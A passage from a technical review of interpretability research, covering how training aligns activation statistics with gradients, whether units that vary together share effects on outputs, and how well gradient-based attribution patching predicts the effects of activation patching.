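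Kang and colleagues looked for this alignment in a convolutional network with four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They found the principal components of each layer's activations and measured how much of the Jacobian's variance the leading components captured. Training raised that share, until a fairly small number of components captured a significant fraction of the variance.

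They also trained the network with gradients estimated from their restricted noise, using the 512 leading components in each convolutional layer. The output layer always received exact gradients. In the first layer, which has 16,384 activations, 512 random directions would contain about 3% of a gradient's squared length. Yet the network came close to the accuracy of ordinary backpropagation, and was much more accurate than when it was trained using noise in all directions with the same number of perturbations. Late in training, with enough samples, noise in all directions sometimes gave a better estimate of the gradient's direction, because the restricted noise misses part of the gradient.

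It took many more components to capture a given share of the Jacobian's variance than the same share of the activation variance. Kang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the weights reflect activations from throughout training, whereas the principal components describe only the current ones. Second, the Jacobian also depends on the weights in later layers, which training shapes through those layers' activations and error signals, and this can make low-variance components important. Similarly, in the linear example, unit 1 has 80% of the activation variance but only half of the final squared gradient.

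### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed a much more exact relationship, which they call the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It concerns three matrices on each side of $W$:

| | Activations | Loss gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input side | $H_a=\mathbb{E}[h_ah_a^\top]$ | $G_a=\mathbb{E}[g_ag_a^\top]$ | $Z_a=W^\top W$ |
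| Output side | $H_b=\mathbb{E}[h_bh_b^\top]$ | $G_b=\mathbb{E}[g_bg_b^\top]$ | $Z_b=WW^\top$ |

$H$ is a second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance $\Sigma$ if the activations have mean zero. The hypothesis is that the three matrices in each row become proportional to one another during training. Each row has three pairs, $H\propto G$, $H\propto Z$ and $G\propto Z$, so there are six alignments in all. $H\propto G$ matters most here because it means that activations vary most along the directions to which the loss is most sensitive, and in the same proportions.

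Weight decay gives an intuitive reason to expect something like this. A unit with no effect on the loss receives no gradient, so weight decay shrinks its incoming weights until its activation disappears. This would soon happen to unit 2 in the three-unit network.

Ziyin and colleagues derive the alignment on the output side from a balance of forces. If $h_a$ stays fixed, one training step changes $h_b$ by $\eta(\|h_a\|^2g_b-\gamma h_b)$. We can use this to work out the change in $h_bh_b^\top$, average it over the data and set the average to zero, since training has settled:

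$$0=\underbrace{z\,\mathbb{E}[g_bh_b^\top+h_bg_b^\top]}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\eta z^2G_b}_{\text{gradient noise}}-\underbrace{2\gamma H_b}_{\text{weight decay}},\qquad z=\mathbb{E}\|h_a\|^2.$$

Noisy gradients spread the activations out, and weight decay pulls them back in. Eliminating the learning term takes two more conditions:

- The average weight update is zero, as at a local minimum. Then $\mathbb{E}[g_bh_a^\top]=\gamma W$, and multiplying on the right by $W^\top$ gives $\mathbb{E}[g_bh_b^\top]=\gamma Z_b$.
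- The average change in $WW^\top$ is zero as well. This gives $zG_b=\gamma^2Z_b$.

Substituting both into the balance gives $H_b=z(1+\tfrac12\eta\gamma)\,Z_b$, so all three matrices are proportional. The argument for the input side is the same with activations and gradients exchanged.

Their Theorem 1 states the general result. It assumes that $\|h_a\|$ and $\|g_b\|$ are about the same on every example, and that $H_a$, $G_b$, $WW^\top$ and $W^\top W$ have stopped changing on average. Then, for some positive constants,

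$$Z_b+c_1G_b=c_2H_b,\qquad Z_a+c_3H_a=c_4G_a,$$

and at a local minimum the six alignments hold. The theorem places no restriction on the loss function or on the rest of the architecture.

### Why full alignment is hard to reach

The two extra conditions conflict. The average change in $WW^\top$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W]\,W^\top+W\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta W]^\top+\mathbb{E}[\Delta W\,\Delta W^\top].$$

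If the average update is zero, the first two terms vanish, so the third must too, which is possible only if every individual update is zero. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not reach such a state unless the batches are large enough, and they regard this as a main cause of imperfect alignment. They expect the problem to be worst in early layers, where the updates point in many different directions.

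The conditions are even stricter if taken literally. If every one-example update were zero, $g_bh_a^\top$ would equal $\gamma W$ on every example, and $W$ would have rank one. The derivation also ignores how a training step on one example affects the others. I therefore read the theorem as a reason to expect some tendency towards alignment, but I would put more weight on the measurements.

Weak weight decay can also prevent alignment. Since $G_b=\gamma^2Z_b/z$, a decay of $\gamma=10^{-4}$ implies a factor of $10^{-8}$ between the two matrices, and training may never reach that ratio. Ziyin and colleagues predict that $H_b\propto Z_b$ and $G_a\propto Z_a$ will be the strongest alignments when decay is weak, and they found this in a six-layer fully connected network. With strong weight decay, all six alignments were strong.

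Even if those two surviving alignments held exactly, the variances of the incoming activations would not indicate which directions had large gradients. Because $H_b=WH_aW^\top$, the relation $H_b\propto WW^\top$ requires $H_a$ to be equally large in every direction in the row space of $W$, but $G_a\propto W^\top W$ can still be very uneven across those directions.

### Powers instead of proportions

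When the full hypothesis fails, a weaker pattern may still hold. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if one alignment holds on each side of $W$, the matrices on the same side are powers of one another, at least within a shared subspace. They call the general version the Polynomial Alignment Hypothesis.

For example, suppose $H_a\propto Z_a$ and $H_b\propto G_b$. Then $H_b=WH_aW^\top\propto Z_b^2$, so $G_b\propto Z_b^2$ as well. Passing the gradient back through $W$ gives

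$$G_a=W^\top G_bW\propto Z_a^3\propto H_a^3.$$

A different pair reverses the relationship. If $G_a\propto Z_a$ and $H_b\propto G_b$, then $G_b$ must be equal in every direction that $W$ writes to, and so must $H_b$. $W$ must therefore whiten the activations, so $W^\top W\propto H_a^{-1}$ and $G_a\propto H_a^{-1}$.

The table below shows what each relation implies if the activations have mean zero and $H_a$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The cosine is computed by treating each matrix as a list of numbers. The last column is the variance times the mean squared gradient, a rough measure of how much the activations' variation along each direction matters to the loss.

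| Relation | Eigenvalues of $G_a$, up to scale | Cosine between $H_a$ and $G_a$ | Variance × squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_a\propto H_a^3$ | 64, 1 | 0.97 | 256 : 1 |
| $G_a\propto H_a$ | 4, 1 | 1 | 16 : 1 |
| $G_a$ equal in both directions | 1, 1 | 0.86 | 4 : 1 |
| $G_a\propto H_a^{-1}$ | ¼, 1 | 0.47 | 1 : 1 |

In the last row, principal component analysis would find the same two directions in the activations and the gradients but rank them in opposite orders. Both rankings would be misleading, because the two directions matter equally to the loss once we account for how far the activations move along each.

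The cosine in that row is still 0.47. Second-moment matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so the cosine between two of them is never negative. A moderately positive value is therefore weak evidence that the rankings agree.

Ziyin and colleagues observe that the inverse relation appears even in ordinary linear regression. We can split the least-squares solution $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)$ into a first layer $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which whitens the activations, and a second layer, which maps the whitened activations to the prediction. The first layer then satisfies $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$.

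### Measurements in trained networks

To measure alignment, Ziyin and colleagues scaled every activation and gradient vector to length 1, subtracted the mean, and computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two covariance matrices. They chose this scaling because it gave the strongest effects in pilot experiments. It also removes the differences in length that the theory assumes are absent. In one fully connected network, a plot of the entries of $H$ against those of $G$ had three branches where the theory predicts one, which suggests that the differences in length matter.

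Alignment was clearest in the last two layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. All six correlations exceeded 0.7 quite early in training and kept rising. These layers are a favourable case because the last layers of well-trained classifiers often undergo neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up with nearly the same activations. Ziyin and colleagues prove that neural collapse in the last layer is equivalent to their hypothesis when the classifier fits its data perfectly and its errors are spread evenly over the outputs.

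Other results were more mixed. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, activations and gradients aligned well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones. In fully connected networks, alignment was better in deeper layers than in early ones, and stronger weight decay always improved it.

Their language model was a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on web text. They compared $H$ and $G$ at the output of each attention head. The two matrices resembled each other more than the activation covariances of different heads did, and more than a head's covariances before and after training did. A random baseline scored about 0.14. The eigenvalues also followed power laws:

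- First layer: the eigenvalues of $H$ grew as the cube of those of $G$.
- Second layer: they grew as the square.
- Later layers: they were roughly proportional.

In the first layer, a thousandfold difference in activation variance corresponded to only a tenfold difference in mean squared gradient, though both quantities gave the same ordering. But these measurements are of the outputs of single heads in a small model, not the residual stream, and Ziyin and colleagues accept that their theory applies only to fully connected layers.

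### Gradients of the loss and gradients of the output

All the $G$ matrices so far come from the loss, but someone studying a finished network usually wants the gradient of an output. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs $y$ with respect to $h$, then

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top(\nabla_y\ell)(\nabla_y\ell)^\top J\big].$$

This is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ if the middle factor averages to a multiple of the identity regardless of $J$. Ziyin and colleagues found that its average is close to a multiple of the identity at the end of training in standard image classification. In general, though, $G$ gives more weight to examples on which the network makes larger errors.

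Suppose the network has one output and a squared-error loss. On one example, the output's gradient with respect to two units is $(1,0)$ and the error is 0.1. On another, the gradient is $(0,1)$ and the error is 1. The output is equally sensitive to both units on average, but the loss-based matrix is $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$, which makes unit 2 look a hundred times as important as unit 1.

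Ziyin and colleagues prefer the loss gradient because it does not depend on the basis we choose for the output. If we replace the output $y$ with $My$, for an invertible matrix $M$, and adjust the loss to undo the change, the loss gradients stay the same but the output gradients do not. This is a good reason to use $G$ in a theory of training, but not in a study of what drives a particular output.

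### The neural feature ansatz

An earlier conjecture uses output gradients, but compares them with weights instead of activations. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network

$$W^\top W\;\propto\;A,\qquad A=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the input to the layer on example $i$. $A$ is the average gradient outer product. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer, and later versions of this one allow $A$ to be raised to some power.

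They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation was above 0.97 for the first layer on four tasks, and above 0.78 in deeper layers on the one task shown. For the tabular tasks, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing $W^\top W$, so these correlations reflect how the weights changed during training, not the complete weight matrices.

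They also compared the derivatives with an intervention, using a network trained to detect lipstick. Both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lips reduced test accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eye region highlighted by $A$ reduced it by 27.22%.

Some of the correlation is built in, because both matrices contain $W$. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, write $A=W^\top KW$, where $K$ is the average gradient outer product with respect to $Wh$. In one synthetic task the correlation was 0.93, and it was still 0.53 when they replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Training therefore accounts only for the rise from 0.53 to 0.93, which is still substantial.

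Beaglehole and colleagues trace the rise to the first steps of gradient descent. Let $\mathcal K$ be the matrix of inner products between the gradients on different examples. The learned part of $W^\top W$ starts to grow in proportion to an expression containing $\mathcal K$, and the corresponding part of $A$ in proportion to the same expression with $\mathcal K^2$ in place of $\mathcal K$. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two usually resemble each other. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between these initial growth terms approaches 1 for very wide networks and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

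They also built a dataset to break the pattern. For a network with one hidden layer of squaring units, define

$$S=\sum_i y_i\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad C=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top.$$

Averaged over random initial weights, $W^\top W$ starts to grow as $S^2$, but the growth of $A$ has an extra term, $SCS$. If $C$ is a multiple of the identity, this term is also a multiple of $S^2$. Beaglehole and colleagues chose inputs and labels that make $SCS$ nearly the identity while $S^2$ has many large off-diagonal entries. With 1,024 examples, inputs and hidden units, the correlation at initialisation fell as they made the dataset more adversarial, closely matching their predictions. The agreement between weights and gradients therefore depends on the covariance of the inputs, even at the very start of training.

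Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, found a case where the ansatz is exact. In a linear network with $L$ layers, $W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/L}$ throughout training if neighbouring layers start out balanced, meaning $W_lW_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$, and the learning rate is very small. With two layers the proof takes one line:

$$A=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=W_1^\top W_1W_1^\top W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2.$$

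Without a balanced start, weight decay brings the layers into balance over time.

Their counterexample needs only two ReLU units. Let $f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. The first-layer weights are the identity, but

$$A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are nonzero because the two units are active together on a quarter of the inputs. $A$ has eigenvalues ¾ and ¼, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. The cosine between the two matrices is still 0.89, so the correlation can be high even when $A$ has a leading direction that the weights lack.

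### An identity that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a condition that must hold once training has converged. With weight decay $\gamma>0$, the gradient of the full training loss with respect to $W$ is zero when $\gamma W=\frac1n\sum_i g_{b,i}\,h_{a,i}^\top$. Multiplying on the left by $W^\top$ gives

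$$W^\top W=\frac{1}{n\gamma}\sum_i g_{a,i}\,h_{a,i}^\top.$$

This requires no assumption about the lengths of activations or gradients. It is also a step in Ziyin and colleagues' derivation, but here it is used without the conditions in that derivation that conflict with it.

In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this identity generally correlated more strongly at convergence than the two sides of the neural feature ansatz. The comparison may slightly understate how well the ansatz holds. According to *FACT*, a later version of the same paper by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, the comparison used $A^{1/2}$, whereas the results for linear networks suggest that the best power depends on depth.

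The two accounts differ more sharply in a constructed example, where the target is $y=0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ and all but one in 100,000 inputs are $(1,1,0,0)$. At that input the gradient is $(0.02,0.02,0,0)$, so $A$ is concentrated on the first two inputs. But the network needs much larger weights on the last two to compute $x_3x_4$ on the rare inputs where it matters. After training, the cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was 0.994 for the new identity and less than 0.068 for $A$. Averaging gradients over the data can therefore miss almost all of a computation that the weights contain.

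In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the theorem's identity is of little use for a network that has not converged.

The theorem also doesn't imply that activations and gradients have similar second moments, because it constrains only the average of their product. Suppose $h_a$ has mean zero and uncorrelated components with variances 4 and 1, and $g_a=\gamma\,(h_1/4,\;h_2)$. The average of $g_ah_a^\top$ is then $\gamma$ times the identity, which satisfies the theorem with $W^\top W=I$. But the first component, which has the larger variance, has a mean squared gradient only a quarter as large as the second's.

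## Do units that vary together also act together?

Training can align the directions in which activations vary with the directions to which the loss is sensitive, but researchers often study individual units instead. They commonly group units whose activations rise and fall together and treat each group as a working part of the network. This assumes that units with similar activations also have similar effects on the output. Lange and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing upstream measures, which relate units to the input, with downstream measures, which relate units to the output.

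### Four measures of similarity

They scored every pair of units in a layer in four ways. In the table, $x$ is the input image, $y$ is the vector of class scores, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over test images.

| Measure | Similarity of units $i$ and $j$ | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance | $\lvert\Sigma_{ij}\rvert$ | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | $\left\lvert\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_xh_i\cdot\nabla_xh_j\right]\right\rvert$ | Upstream |
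| Output sensitivity | $\left\lvert\mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\dfrac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right]\right\rvert$ | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | $\left\lvert\mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right]\right\rvert$ | Downstream |

Because of the absolute values, two units that always change in opposite directions count as similar. Each measure also has a normalised version,

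$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}},$$

which doesn't change if we rescale a unit. For covariance, this is the absolute correlation.

The formulas give some reason to expect agreement within each family. If the inputs vary only a little, then $\Sigma\approx J_h\Sigma_xJ_h^\top$, where $J_h=\partial h/\partial x$ and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the pixels. Input sensitivity uses $J_hJ_h^\top$, the same product without $\Sigma_x$. Downstream, a ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so the loss Hessian is $J^\top H_yJ$, where $J=\partial y/\partial h$ and $H_y$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores. Output sensitivity uses $J^\top J$, which leaves out $H_y$.

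Nothing similar connects the two families. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs with variance 1, and let

$$h=(a,\;a,\;b,\;b),\qquad y=(h_1+h_3,\;h_2+h_4).$$

Covariance and input sensitivity both pair unit 1 with unit 2, and unit 3 with unit 4. Output sensitivity pairs unit 1 with unit 3, and unit 2 with unit 4, because units that receive the same input can affect different outputs.

### From similarities to clusters

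To find groups, Lange and colleagues ignored each unit's similarity to itself, scaled the remaining similarities to sum to 1, and looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score, a measure from network science:

$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right).$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that lies between units in cluster $c$, and $a_c$ is the sum of those units' similarities to every unit in the layer. Under the null model, the share expected within the cluster by chance is $a_c^2$.

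In the four-unit example, each covariance cluster has $e_c=a_c=\tfrac12$, so $Q=2(\tfrac12-\tfrac14)=\tfrac12$. If we keep the covariances but use the output-sensitivity clusters, $e_c$ is zero and $Q$ is $-\tfrac12$. Putting all the units in one cluster gives $Q=0$.

Finding the best grouping for a real layer would take too long, so Lange and colleagues split the units repeatedly using eigenvectors, then improved the result by moving randomly chosen units between clusters. The procedure also determined the number of clusters, which rarely exceeded six in a layer of 64 units.

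### Little agreement between the families

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of weight decay, an L1 penalty (which penalises the absolute size of the weights) or dropout. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, leaving 249. As a baseline, they used 500 untrained networks. The published version instead used 100 untrained networks of each architecture, and added networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers.

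Clusters from the two upstream measures usually resembled each other, as did those from the downstream measures, but upstream clusters bore little resemblance to downstream ones. The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly similar results. The same pattern appeared in the wider and deeper networks. Although input sensitivity is a derivative, its clusters resembled those from covariance more than those from the other derivatives.

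Normalising the measures made little difference on average, so differences in the scale of the units cannot explain the split.

Training increased the agreement between the families only slightly. Much of the agreement between the two downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, as we might expect from their shared $J$. The upstream measures agreed only after training, and only weakly unless the regularisation was fairly strong. Under a strong L1 penalty, the upstream clusters agreed moderately with the downstream ones, but only if the downstream measures were not normalised.

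Two different groupings can have almost the same $Q$, so a mismatch between clusters might mean very little. Lange and colleagues therefore scored the clusters from each measure on the similarities from every other measure, as in the four-unit calculation above, and still found the split between the families.

The null model is more debatable. It comes from the study of randomly connected graphs, and Lange and colleagues doubt that it describes how similar units would be by chance. A poor null model could have hidden some agreement between the families, though the same null model revealed agreement within each family.

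The measures average before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative similarities can cancel, as slopes do in an average derivative. A function spread over a combination of units may not appear as a cluster. Lange and colleagues didn't ablate any clusters, so their downstream results describe only small changes. They note that digit recognition may not divide naturally into parts, and that the two families might agree better on more structured tasks.

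### Dropout and redundant units

Dropout raised $Q$ more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would make networks less modular by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, so they concluded that the units within each cluster had become more like copies of one another. The effect was much weaker in the wider networks.

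A short calculation shows why dropout encourages copying. Suppose $k$ units all carry the same signal $s$, and their outgoing weights $w_i$ sum to 1. Dropout disables each unit with probability $p$ and divides the surviving activations by $1-p$ to keep the average the same. This adds noise to the output with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,s^2\sum_iw_i^2.$$

The noise is smallest when every weight is $1/k$, which makes the sum of the squared weights $1/k$. At $p=0.5$, the variance is $s^2$ with one unit and $s^2/10$ with ten. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018) had already suggested that copying information across units could protect a network from dropout.

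Redundancy also makes the three kinds of analysis give different results for single units. Each of the ten copies has a correlation of 1 with the signal, but its gradient is 0.1, and ablating it removes only a tenth of the signal, while ablating all ten removes all of it. A researcher who tests one unit at a time could easily conclude that the signal doesn't matter.

Dropout also seems to affect how units are connected. In work described by CHAI (2021), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Filan and colleagues grouped units by the strength of their connections. Networks trained with pruning and dropout often divided into groups more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

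Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Noise of constant size, which acts like weight decay, left the four computations mixed together. When the noise grew with the activation, as dropout noise does, nonlinear networks developed four separate sets of connections. In such a network, units that share an input also share an output, so upstream and downstream clusters should match, but Qian and colleagues looked for clusters only in the weights.

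### Selective units and ablation

A similar question arises for single units. Researchers often describe a unit by the class of images that activates it most, but the network may not depend on that unit to recognise the class. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was with the index

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

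Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the effect on the test loss. In convolutional networks, they treated a whole feature map, the output of one filter applied across the image, as a unit. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and $-0.428$ in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Early layers produced most of the negative relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, selective units were no more important than others. They warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

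In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed about overall accuracy but found a different pattern in individual classes. One of their networks, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 types of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half the units in the same layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Ablating a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

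Overall accuracy is a poor test of how much selective units matter. A unit with a selectivity index of 1 outputs zero on every image outside its class, so zero-ablation changes nothing on those images. With 1,000 equally common classes, ablating it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network loses the class completely. Ablating a less selective unit can lower accuracy across many classes. Accuracy on individual classes is a fairer comparison because selectivity describes a unit's relationship to one class.

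Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage from ablation, because some class will lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the layer, which is a fair baseline because it has the same bias. The worst-hit class lost more accuracy when they ablated units than when they ablated random directions.

They also tested whether correlations predict the effects of ablation. For each unit, they computed the correlation between its activation and the network's predicted probability for every class. They then trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict, from these correlations, which class would suffer most if a given unit were ablated. On units from two other networks, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing. So the correlations were informative about causal effects, but not enough to identify the right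 class for most units.

Ablating several units together shows redundancy more clearly. Zhou and colleagues removed ten units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Accuracy on that class fell by over 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Adding dropout to the layer greatly reduced the damage from ablating any single unit, as we would expect if dropout creates copies of units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed that single selective units seem unimportant but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they ablated many units.

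### Training without selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units at all. They added the average selectivity index to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity throughout the network.

Lowering selectivity did little harm. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Cutting selectivity twentyfold in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Training for more selectivity always reduced accuracy, to about 25% in the most extreme case for the 18-layer network.

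Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty would not apply. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. These were more selective than single units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased.

This result is compatible with Zhou's finding about the bed unit. A network can learn to recognise bedrooms without selective units, but an ordinary network that has learned a bed unit may still rely on it.

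### Larger networks

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of class-selective units depends on their depth and the stage of training. They trained ten 50-layer networks on ImageNet and ablated growing numbers of units, starting with the most selective. In the trained networks, this did less damage than ablating units in a random order in the early and middle parts, but more in the last part. Selectivity may therefore be a better guide to a unit's importance near the output.

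Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch of training and then fell. Ablating selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later. Strongly penalising selectivity from the start permanently reduced accuracy unless they removed the penalty, whereas a penalty that began after the first epoch had little effect. They conclude that many selective units in trained networks are left over from early training, so a unit can remain strongly correlated with a class after it has lost most of its usefulness to the network.

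Results from language models are less consistent. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, and another in which ablating a "sentiment neuron" had mixed effects.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided each model's units into four groups and either ablated one group or kept only that group. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, different groups specialised in different classes, even without training that encouraged separate groups. Among the language models, Gemma showed hardly any specialisation across types of chemistry problem, and in GPT-2 and Pythia a single group usually could not solve an example alone. But the researchers' modular training used arbitrary blocks of units rather than units that were active together,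 so the results don't settle whether units that vary together in a language model also act together.

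## How well do gradients predict the results of patching?

Units that vary together often have different effects on the output. Gradients are more closely related to interventions, because a gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small intervention. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of large interventions. These estimates are nearly perfect for some components and useless for others, and the errors have a few well-understood causes.

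### Attribution patching

Let $x$ be a prompt on which the model does whatever we want to explain, and let $x'$ be the reference prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Let $n(x)$ be the activation of one component on $x$, and let $L$ be a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two answers. If $\delta=n(x')-n(x)$, patching the component changes $L$ by

$$I(n)=\delta^\top\int_0^1\nabla L\big(n(x)+t\delta\big)\,dt.$$

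This is exact, and it uses the average gradient along the straight path between the two activations. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces that average with the gradient at the start of the path, which leaves only the first-order Taylor term:

$$\hat I(n)=\delta^\top\nabla L\big(n(x)\big).$$

This takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on $x$, however many components there are. Exact patching can need billions of forward passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion MLP units to patch when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. (They count a unit separately at each position.)

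Researchers have suggested using attribution patching as a filter, ranking all the components by their estimated effects and then patching only the top ones to measure their true effects. Underestimates are then more serious than overestimates, because an important component may never be patched, whereas an overestimate only wastes one forward pass.

### A saturated sigmoid

Suppose a unit's activation passes through the sigmoid function $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, and we patch it from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of about −0.995. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.00247, so attribution patching predicts a change of $-12\times0.00247\approx-0.03$.

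Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues developed to measure the importance of inputs, instead averages the slope over several points on the path. Five points already give a good answer here:

| Activation | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.026 | 0.082 |

The estimate is now $-12\times0.082\approx-0.98$. Averaging only the slopes at the two ends would not help, since the sigmoid is equally flat at −6.

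The gradient's prediction can also be much too large. If the unit starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and we patch it to 12, the gradient predicts a rise of 3, but the true rise is 0.5.

### Saturated attention

Sigmoids like this one occur throughout a transformer. At each position, an attention head scores the key vectors at that position and earlier ones against a query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid function of its score. A head that attends almost entirely to one position is therefore on the flat part of the curve, and attribution patching may miss the effect of changing its keys or queries.

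Kramár and colleagues repair this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, by computing the softmax exactly. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on $x'$ and record the queries.
2. Run it on $x$ and record the keys and the attention weights $A$.
3. Combine each query from $x'$ with the keys from $x$ to get the attention weights $A'$ that patching would produce.
4. Estimate the effect as $(A'-A)^\top\nabla_A L$, where $\nabla_A L$ is the gradient with respect to the attention weights.

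In the sigmoid example, step 3 gives the exact change of −0.995, so only the rest of the network needs a linear approximation. Keys take more work because each key can affect many queries. But changing one attention score leaves the ratios between the other weights the same, and Kramár and colleagues use this to handle keys and queries together with less computation than two forward passes.

They tested the repair on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a reference prompt about Beijing. Many of the components that attribution patching had ranked far too low were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights substantially. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of these errors.

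### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so patching changes $L$ by 1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large in magnitude for the indirect effect, the estimated total is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

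AtP\* addresses this with a second repair, called GradDrop. For each of the $L_0$ layers in turn, it blocks the gradient that flows back through that layer's contribution to the residual stream and computes a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$. It then averages the absolute values:

$$\hat c(n)=\frac{1}{L_0-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_0}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L_0-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose that in a 24-layer model the indirect effect of −9 passes entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score is $(10+22\times0.1)/23\approx0.53$, which is much closer than 0.1 to the true effect of 1. But a component whose true effect is 0.1 could get the same score, so GradDrop is better at preventing missed components than at estimating the size of an effect.

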